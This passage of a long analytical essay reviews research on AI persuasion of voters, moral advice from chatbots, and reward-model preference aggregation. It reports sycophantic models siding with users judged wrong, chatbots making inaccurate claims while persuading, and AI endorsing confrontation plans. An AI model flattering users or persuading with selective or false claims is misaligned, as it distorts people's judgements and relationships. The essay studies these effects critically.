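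This evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims without changing other things too. The limits on length and speed also gave participants more time to think of objections. The 89% figure applies to the averages of 13 groups and would be much lower for individual conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the case. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, as the news about care homes did for the voter considering work permits. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Their data don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for AI's influence on values, because someone might be glad to have changed her mind after hearing a consideration she had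 overlooked, but probably not because a long list impressed her.

Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on facts.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and the 1.9 pp estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 pp). The earlier British study, which followed people for only a month, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

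### What happens when the AI can't use facts?

The best way to test whether an AI persuades people through facts is to forbid it from using them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland. They had already run a simpler experiment before the 2024 presidential election in the United States. In each country, they randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Voters rated their preference on a scale from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other.

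In the United States, people who talked to the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris AI. The corresponding gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The AI pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so if it was equally persuasive on both sides, each conversation moved people by only about half the gap. The British figures are not directly comparable, because they compare people the AI tried to persuade with people it did not try to persuade.

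When the researchers told the AI not to use facts, the gap shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Canadian voters who had talked to the AI that supported the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to the other AI. This difference shrank to 2.9 percentage points when the AI was told not to use facts. In Poland, the instruction made no clear difference to first-round voting intentions.

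However, besides ruling out facts, the instruction told the AI not to use rationality, counterevidence or any other strategy based on reasons. In one example, the AI compared the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, to a ship's captain in rough seas and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore compares facts and arguments with metaphors and encouragement. It can't show how well an AI would persuade people with good moral arguments and no facts.

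In the Polish experiment, as in Britain, tailoring the message to the listener mattered little. An AI that made the same general case to everybody produced a gap only 1.6 points smaller than one that adapted to each voter, and that difference could have been due to chance.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), in all three countries the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the right-wing candidate, even though the researchers had told it to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge.

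### Why do corrected figures so often change nothing?

Earlier research gives good reason to doubt that facts change political judgements. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin report seven survey experiments, conducted over 11 years, in which they gave participants the correct figure. Participants lowered their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration. The researchers suggest that exaggerated estimates may be a result of hostility to immigrants rather than a cause of it.

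Corrections of politicians have had similar results. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), showed people fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during his 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but did not make his supporters like him any less.

If these results held for AI, the influence version of the confinement claim would be much more plausible. A chatbot could correct every false belief about immigration and leave people's views on immigration policy almost unchanged. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that lists of facts rarely change minds "unless a bot is doing the persuading". But the experiments with and without chatbots also differ in several other ways.

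One difference is whether the facts bear on what people care about. Someone who opposes immigration because she fears for local wages has no reason to change her mind on learning that immigrants make up 13% of the population rather than 25%. An AI that makes 25 or 37 claims in support of a policy is much more likely to address her concern. An experiment without AI supports this explanation. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal gave Americans five statistics, which covered immigrants' characteristics as well as their numbers. This improved attitudes to immigrants, especially among people who had started out hostile, and the improvement lasted at least a month.

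The chatbots in the experiments also chose facts to argue for a policy or a candidate, and could answer objections. A correction only replaces a false figure with a true one, whichever side that helps, and leaves people to decide what follows from it. Trump's supporters could accept that he had got a number wrong and still prefer him to his opponent for other reasons.

Familiarity probably matters as well. Most of the American voters who talked to an AI about Trump and Harris had already heard a great deal about both, and the gap was only 2.9 points. Lin and colleagues ran another experiment on a less familiar question, a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those whom the AI urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those it urged to vote no. Immigration is more like the presidential race than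 the psychedelics measure, since most people have held views on it for years.

Finally, some participants in the AI experiments may have reported a change of opinion because they thought the researchers wanted one. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this is a hard way to explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good reason to believe in the 1.9 pp that remained, but weaker evidence about the other 11 pp, which may have been real changes of opinion that faded or answers that participants never fully meant. This problem affects their comparison between AI and people much less, because participants had the same reasons to please the researchers in both cases.

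The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. A neutral correction of one figure usually does not change a political judgement, but a long conversation full of relevant facts chosen to support one side often does, at least for a while. An ordinary chatbot's answer falls somewhere between the two, because it contains many facts and often addresses the user's particular concern, but no one has instructed the chatbot to support a particular conclusion.

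### Did people's values change?

People can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. A chatbot could win the voter over to more work permits by changing her forecast of wages or by reminding her of care homes. It could also change her values by persuading her that a temporary fall in builders' pay is not so bad. The experiments measured only agreement with policies, so they don't show whether people's values changed.

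Part of every reported shift is therefore probably a change in factual belief, which the influence version can allow. But the AI picked evidence to suit one side, and some of its claims were false. A person whose forecast has been distorted may reach a judgement she would reject if she knew more, even though her values have not changed.

The Massachusetts experiment provides some evidence on whether the AI changed people's general principles or only their views on particular drugs. Among people without strong views on psychedelics, the AI's arguments also affected attitudes to legalising drugs in general, with a gap of 8.9 points between the two groups. On cannabis, the gap was only 2.6 points and could have been chance. This suggests that the AI didn't change people's views on how far the state should restrict what adults consume. However, cannabis was already legal in Massachusetts, so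 people may have had settled opinions about it that wouldn't shift even if their general principles did.

### Help with writing

In all these experiments, the AI openly argued for a position, but people's views may also shift when AI only helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media was good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest sentence continuations favouring one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction.

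The assistant used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and covered a single topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other colleagues, has since extended the result. In its two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about contested questions such as the death penalty while an assistant offered slanted suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

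Participants who read similar suggestions as ordinary text changed their attitudes less than those who received them while writing. So the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. People who write down an argument, even with help, may come to regard it as their own. That would differ from persuasion by the long lists of claims in the chatbot experiments, because a suggested phrase of a few words contains hardly any facts.

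Writing help does not always shift political opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave some people an AI assistant during online conversations with political opponents. It suggested ways to phrase their messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but policy positions did not change. The assistant was meant to improve the conversation and did not favour either side. This suggests that slanted suggestions, rather than writing help itself, shift opinions on policy.

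Even that assistant changed how people thought their opponents should be treated, which is arguably a value judgement too. Most people would welcome the change, but a tool meant only to help users write still affected their values.

### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been told to persuade them, but there is much less research on these conversations. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that tended to favour Joe Biden over Trump. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but about a fifth of Trump's supporters reported less support for him afterwards. Some people would have given a slightly lower rating the second time anyway, so the models probably influenced fewer than a fifth. Hackenburg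 and colleagues cite this study and another, by Yousefi and Madsen, as evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views.

The effects in everyday use will depend partly on how one-sided the answers are. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, personalisation added a slant much weaker than the one-sided arguments in the persuasion experiments. But users may be less wary of this slant because the chatbot doesn't appear to be campaigning.

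Chatbots can also leave people better informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people in Britain to research political issues either with an AI or by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

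This result gives some support to the claim that AI can be confined to factual work. But learning relevant facts sometimes gives people good reason to revise their political views. The study also compared AI with search, which itself involves choices about which facts to show first. A chatbot could be as informative as a search engine and still lead people towards different conclusions.

People may resist a chatbot they believe is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. The chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This distrust might protect people against a chatbot with a known slant, but it could also make them ignore one that was right. Knowing only that an argument comes from an AI seems to offer less protection,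 since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

### From an experiment to an electorate

Persuading people was easier in the experiments than it is in real politics. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss an issue chosen for them. In the 2026 British study, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a survey, people can ignore the chatbot, close it or ask about something else, and Vargiu and Nai point out that many opposing messages compete for their attention. However, participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them wary.

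On the other hand, people seemed willing to keep talking. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average. Campaigns also have reasons to start such conversations with voters who wouldn't do so themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

According to CITP Blog, estimates of the share of American adults who have asked AI about elections vary with the wording of the question, from 8% in a Pew Research Center survey to 40% in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Neither figure necessarily includes people who read AI-generated summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

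The table gives a rough estimate of what the average shift across the whole adult population would be if everyone who has asked AI about an election had one conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 study, and every conversation pushed in the same direction.

| Share of adults who ask AI about elections | Shift straight afterwards | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.0 pp | 0.15 pp |
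| 40% | 5.2 pp | 0.76 pp |

For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on voting at less than 1 percentage point. Even the smaller effects in the table could matter in a close election if they changed votes, although agreement with a policy is only loosely related to how people vote.

The calculation overstates the effect of ordinary use, because commercial chatbots don't normally try to win arguments and probably don't all push the same way. Grok and OpenAI's model, for example, made opposite choices in the midterm races. Opposing effects could cancel out in the national average, but the influence version is about how individuals reach their judgements. If one chatbot moved a million people to the left and another moved a million to the right, the polls would barely change, although two million people would have changed their minds.

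The calculation may also understate the effect, because it counts only one conversation per person. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might hear similar facts and emphasis hundreds of times. That repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or she might get used to it and stop paying attention. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. To answer it, researchers would have to follow regular users for months and compare them with similar people who had agreed not to ask a chatbot about politics.

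## What happens when people take moral advice from AI?

Experiments on policies and candidates leave it unclear whether anyone's values changed, because a chatbot that supplies facts also changes people's forecasts. Moral dilemmas avoid much of this problem because participants are given the facts in advance, such as how many people will die if somebody acts and how many if nobody does, and judge only whether the act would be right.

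### Two advisers with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss moral dilemmas with one of two models built from GPT-4o. One model argued from deontology, the duty-based view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the models, in two or three exchanges on average, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

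Counting utilitarian verdicts would be misleading, because someone may accept a harmful act out of concern for the people it saves or out of indifference to its victim. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm would prevent something worse, so a utilitarian accepts the act and a deontologist rejects it. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little, so both reject it. Let *U* be the probability that utilitarian reasoning settles a person's verdict, and let *D* be the probability that an objection to causing harm settles it when utilitarian reasoning doesn't. Then

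share of acts rejected when the principles agree = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

share of acts rejected when the principles conflict = (1 − *U*)*D*.

*U* is the share of acts a person rejects when the principles agree minus the share they reject when the principles conflict. Dividing the second share by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Suppose Anna and Ben each reject 4 of the 10 acts when the principles conflict, but Anna rejects 9 of the 10 when they agree and Ben rejects only 5. Anna's *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her *D* is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ben's *U* is 0.1 and his *D* is about 0.44. They gave the utilitarian answer equally often when the principles conflicted, but Ben seems to have done so mainly because harm troubles him less.

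The table shows the average scores in the first study, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 1.

| Model | Inclination measured | Before | During the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Duty-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

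Each model strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no clear effect on the other. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in duty-based inclination and 0.73 in utilitarian inclination. The second gap means that a random person from the utilitarian model's group would have a stronger utilitarian inclination than one from the other group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. About 72% of the duty-based shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained after the two weeks, whereas less than half of the effect of the British political conversations lasted a month.

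Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the verdict they reached with the model. The researchers chose a two-week gap to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a better test. The sample was also small. Of 160 people recruited, 34 dropped out, leaving about 60 in each group, so the true difference in duty-based inclination could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

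The first study also had no group that talked to a neutral model, so it is unclear how much of each shift came from the principles the researchers had given the AI. Talking any dilemma through with a patient partner might strengthen some moral inclinations on its own. Practice at judging dilemmas can't explain the results, because it would have affected both groups in the same way.

A second study, of 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. The duty-based model again strengthened duty-based inclination, by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, but this time it also weakened utilitarian inclination, by 0.75. The utilitarian model strengthened only utilitarian inclination.

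Participants then rated 11 policies their local government might introduce, none of which the models had been set up to discuss. The researchers estimated how much each model affected these ratings through its effect on people's moral inclinations. Stronger duty-based inclination lowered agreement with 10 of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered the intention to vote for all 11. The policies included freedom of choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the use of torture on terrorists, so the shift did not favour the left or the right. The researchers suggest that people who worry more about taking part in wrongdoing prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian model had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what the consequences would be.

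These policy results are less secure than those on dilemmas. They estimate only the part of the change that passed through people's measured inclinations. If the duty-based model simply made people more cautious, that could have affected both their verdicts on dilemmas and their views on new policies. Even so, this experiment comes closer than the political ones to showing that AI can change values, because the dilemmas fixed most of the facts, but some participants may have doubted those facts, and a model could have encouraged them to.

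### Advice that contradicts itself

A model can influence people even if it has no consistent moral outlook. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

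The researchers then showed one of these answers to American participants and asked them about a runaway trolley that was about to kill five people. In one version, someone could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, and in the other, someone could stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Most people usually accept switching the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. The advice shifted judgements in both versions and reversed the majority verdict in the bridge version. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

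Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. If they were right, the judgements they said they would have made should not have varied with the advice they read, but they did, in most cases by nearly as much as their actual judgements. Participants seem to have mistaken ChatGPT's view for their own.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, because the rest could not correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this exclusion in advance, but it means the result applies to people who read the advice attentively. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed up with 1,925 participants and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. Some decisions were hard to influence with either kind of advice, particularly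 those based on negative emotions.

### Moral verdicts in everyday conversations

In both experiments, researchers chose the moral question and made sure people received advice on it. *Who's in Charge?* examines how people use language models in practice, using about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

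*Who's in Charge?* counts a value judgement as distorted if it doesn't reflect the values the person actually holds. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. He knows the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI pressures him, without his noticing, to put economic needs first. The researchers could not observe people's deeper values, so they measured only whether a conversation had the potential to distort value judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations on a four-level scale. The table combines the study's definitions with the rates in Anthropic's summary of it.

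| Potential for distortion | What happens in the conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives | All others |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority over the decision | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

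If the same severe rate applied to 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 48,000 of them would be severe. Severe cases also arise outside relationships. In one group, users asked the AI to judge public figures, neighbours and business opponents. It called people "pathetic" or "monsters", assigned blame in percentages and praised plans to confront them.

The researchers found no case in this sample where the AI had clearly distorted a user's value judgement. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because they could detect it only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people may not notice that their judgement has changed. Most participants who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem did not notice that it had changed theirs.

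The scale reflects a view about how an adviser should behave, because it treats helping users clarify their own values as safe and telling them what is right as risky, even when the AI's verdict is sound. A user who means to humiliate his sister and repeatedly asks Claude if that is acceptable might be better off with a firm no. *Who's in Charge?* partly allows for this, saying that deference to an adviser is not always harmful. But the researchers also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and someone who believes that some moral views are true could reasonably want an adviser to say which ones.

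Users chose to ask questions such as "am I wrong?" in nearly all the conversations with moderate or severe potential, and they seldom challenged the answers. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic would help but would not be enough, because people were giving up their judgement voluntarily.

### When the adviser takes the user's side

A sycophantic adviser mostly tells people that they are right and has no principles of its own to pass on. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Other forum members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time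 on average. In one example from the study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote messages to the other person in a conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared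 with 50% after sycophantic advice.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from the flattery, because there was no neutral adviser to compare with. Part of it may have come from critical advice that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral condition was hard to create because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

Sycophantic advice probably hardens existing judgements more than it changes the values behind them. A man who turned up two hours late to his sister's birthday dinner may believe, both before and after talking to an AI, that people should apologise when they let others down. The AI persuades him that he didn't let her down. It can do this through selection, leaving his sister out of its reply much as an answer about work permits might leave out care homes. The researchers found that sycophantic replies were less likely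 to mention the other person or their point of view.

The influence version of the confinement claim fails in this man's case even if his principles stay the same, because he might have reconsidered without the AI. Repetition could change his principles too. Someone who hears after every quarrel that he had good reasons may come to expect less of himself in general, but researchers can't test this with a single conversation.

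A popular model with fixed principles would draw many users towards the same outlook, while sycophantic models would leave both sides of a quarrel more certain that they were right, even if both had consulted the same model. Study participants preferred the sycophantic adviser, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so developers who train on user feedback have a reason to keep their models sycophantic.

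### Is it a mistake to take someone's word on a moral question?

The experiments show that people adopt moral views from AI. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with doing so, even when the source is right. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because a source holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. People routinely defer in this way on factual matters without being thought less of, as most patients do when they take an antibiotic without being able to explain why it works.

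In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she trusts, who says it is, and she believes him. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may even know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to others or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather. Hills thinks this matters because acting well includes acting for the right reasons, and because people owe each other justifications for what they do.

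Hills's objection doesn't rule out all moral advice. She accepts that people can listen to others and weigh what they hear, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions for an hour may give Eleanor more understanding than a friend who gives a one-word answer. The experiments described here did not directly measure whether users gain that understanding. Testing users on new dilemmas would help show whether they do, because a person who has understood a principle can apply it to cases she hasn't discussed. The shift in policy views that Lyu and colleagues reported is a kind of transfer, but it doesn't look much like understanding, because a duty not to cause harm is a good reason to oppose torture but a less obvious reason to oppose restrictions on guns.

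Other philosophers are less worried about moral deference. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that relying on other people's moral judgement is ordinary and often sensible, for instance when someone suspects her own is biased. A manager who has to discipline a friend may do better to follow a fair-minded colleague's advice than to trust her own reasoning. On this view, deferring to an AI would also be reasonable if its judgement were good.

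But people can defer sensibly only if they know whose judgement is good. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), Sarah McGrath argues that this is much harder in ethics than elsewhere. Anyone can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window the next day, without knowing any meteorology, but there is no comparable check on moral advice. People can compare the advice with their own moral views, but then they tend to trust whoever agrees with them. The sycophancy experiments suggest that this happens, since participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest".

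Testing an adviser on cases where nearly everyone agrees, before trusting it on the hard ones, would screen out an adviser that approved of slavery. It would not distinguish between the two models in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, because their principles give the same answer in the ten dilemmas where the harm achieves too little and opposite answers in the ten where people most need advice.

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

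In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a way to get moral help from a machine without treating it as a moral expert. They start from the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, reasons consistently and has no personal stake. The artificial adviser would approximate this judge but take its moral principles from the user. For example, a shopper who wants to avoid cruelty to animals and limit her carbon emissions could ask which of two brands of eggs to buy. The adviser would have far more information than she does about farms and transport, and neither fatigue nor packaging would affect its answer.

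This is the confinement claim applied to ethics, with the machine responsible for facts and logic and the person for values. This division works well when the user has one clear principle. But if the eggs from the kinder farm travel 500 miles further, the advice depends on how much cruelty the user would accept to avoid a given amount of carbon, which she may never have thought about. The adviser could ask her. If it inferred an answer from her past purchases instead, it would be making part of the value judgement for her.

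Principles also need interpretation. A user who tells the adviser that he values loyalty may not have decided whether loyalty requires him to hide a friend's affair. An adviser that applied every user's principles would help a bigot discriminate more consistently. To prevent this, the developers would have to limit which principles it accepted, and those limits would be moral judgements that the user had not made.

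### Are an adviser's questions neutral?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose an AI that would help the user reason through a decision in dialogue rather than recommend one. It would challenge her factual assumptions, ask what she meant by her terms and point out gaps in her logic. This answers much of Hills's concern, because someone who has had to defend her view is likely to understand her reasons for it.

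In its strictest form, such an adviser would only ask questions, but it could still influence the answer. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to invite her brother to her wedding after he insulted her fiancé. An adviser might ask how she would feel in 20 years if her brother had not been there, or what an invitation would tell her fiancé about her loyalty to him. Neither question contains a claim that anyone could check, but the first directs her attention to her family and the second to her marriage. The adviser also has to decide when to stop. If it questions her first answer until she doubts it and then stops, her second answer will stand, even though the same questioning might have made her doubt that one too.

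An AI can influence people even when it leaves a subject alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in a preprint that someone may tell a chatbot what she thinks of a situation and ask what to do next. If it offers practical suggestions without questioning her account, she can reasonably take that as agreement. For example, a chatbot that never asks a woman whether her brother has apologised might leave her more certain that he should have.

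A designer could prevent some of the damage that sycophantic advice does by having the AI adviser always ask how a decision would look to each person it affects. But this assumes that everyone's viewpoint deserves a hearing, and someone still has to decide who counts as affected. Many people would accept that assumption for decisions about a wedding, but the two sides of the immigration debate disagree partly about how much weight to give people outside the country.

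Researchers could measure the effect of the questions by adapting Lyu and colleagues' experiment. One model would ask only about rules and promises, another only about consequences, and neither would express a view. If people's inclinations moved apart as they did in the original experiment, that would suggest the choice of questions alone can shift values. The scale in *Who's in Charge?* might not capture this effect, because an adviser that seemed only to help users explore their values could be placed in its lowest category.

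### Chess engines have scores

Prewitt objects to taking moral advice from AI because nobody can score it the way they can score chess. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and anyone can test that by having them play. A chess engine's results don't depend on what players think of it. Developers could score a moral adviser on features people associate with good judgement, or ask a panel of wise people to mark its answers, but whoever chose the features or the panel would already have taken a moral position.

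How often people agree with the adviser is an obvious but unreliable substitute, because agreement can rise when people start deferring to the AI, as Prewitt fears they will with moral predictions, or when the AI learns to tell them what they want to hear. Lyu and colleagues' two models each drew people towards its own principles, so both would have seemed to be improving by this measure, even though their principles contradict each other.

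Prewitt concludes that if people keep their independence, scores on tests of AI's moral judgement will level off at about the human level, and that this would be a success for the culture. But by his own argument, a plateau would also be hard to interpret, since scores might level off because the AI had surpassed its users and they refused to listen.

Prewitt's argument may also count against moral influence from parents, teachers and novelists, since nobody has an independent score for them either. Yet he accepts that people rightly let other humans influence their values. If people needed a score to recognise moral progress, they could not say that abolishing slavery was an improvement. Most people are sure that it was, and they can give reasons, including that slavery's defenders relied on false claims about the people they enslaved. Prewitt would answer that human advisers stand behind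 their values as members of a society, which an AI does not. AI also differs in scale, since one widely used model can repeat the same mistake a million times, while a thousand friends giving advice will make different ones.

People can detect some bad advice without first agreeing on what is right. Krügel and colleagues could fault ChatGPT because it gave opposite answers to the same question about the trolley problem, so at least one answer was wrong. This check works when only the wording changes. It is less decisive when the case changes, because people then have to decide whether the change matters morally. A utilitarian may think it inconsistent to accept switching a trolley to another track but reject pushing a man in front of it, while a follower of Kant sees an important difference because the push uses the man's body to stop the trolley.

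Factual checks catch other errors, because much moral advice depends on claims about what somebody did or meant. If a chatbot tells a woman to leave her partner for deliberately ignoring her when he was actually in hospital, the advice is bad whatever one thinks about loyalty. Reviewers could also check whether an adviser left out facts that would change the user's mind, such as the sister's side of a quarrel about a late arrival.

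An adviser that people often regret following is probably a poor one, so regret also provides some evidence about AI advice. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their judgement, but ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that conflicted with their values. A lack of regret doesn't show that the advice was good, however. People who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations highly, and someone whose values had changed might look back on the advice with approval.

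Both models that Lyu and colleagues built could pass all of these tests, since each could apply its principle consistently, get its facts right and satisfy most users. A person choosing which to consult would still have to decide whether it is ever right to harm one person to save several others, which is the question she would be asking the models.

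## What does an AI that models preferences do to them?

A developer who did not want to choose between a duty-based adviser and a utilitarian one could let the public choose, by building a chatbot that gives the answers people prefer. Developers already do something similar when they train chatbots on raters' choices, as do the companies that choose posts and videos for their users. What people prefer is a question of fact, and a company can measure it without taking a side. But a system that serves people's preferences also has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and it may change what people prefer.

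### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers have to turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the most common method, the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo system used in chess. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, a rater picks A with probability

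1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training program adjusts the scores until they match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters compare two summaries of the immigration debate. Summary A opens with builders' wages and summary B with care homes, and 60% of the raters prefer A. The model fits this by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. So far, the scores only record a fact, and anyone who knows the gap between them can work out that the raters split 60–40.

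That split almost disappears when the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They normally include a penalty for moving far from the model they started with, partly to stop the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Under the usual form of this penalty, the best strategy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(*d*/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either summary at first and *β* is 0.1, the odds of A become

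exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

so it gives A about 98% of the time. With *β* at 1 it would give A 60% of the time, and with *β* at 10 only 51%. The raters' choices are the same in all three cases, so they can't tell the developers how strong the penalty should be. A public that is divided 60–40 over which consideration should come first could end up with a chatbot that nearly always puts the majority's first.

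The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. It assumes that each answer has one underlying score and that raters who pick the lower-scoring answer do so at random. This is reasonable when raters are judging facts, because many people's errors tend to cancel out. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, expect input from a broader group to make feedback about truthfulness more accurate for this reason. But on a question of value, raters in the minority may not have made an error. The model can't distinguish 100 undecided raters who each have a 60% chance of picking A from 60 people who would always pick A and 40 who would always pick B.

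### Training as an election

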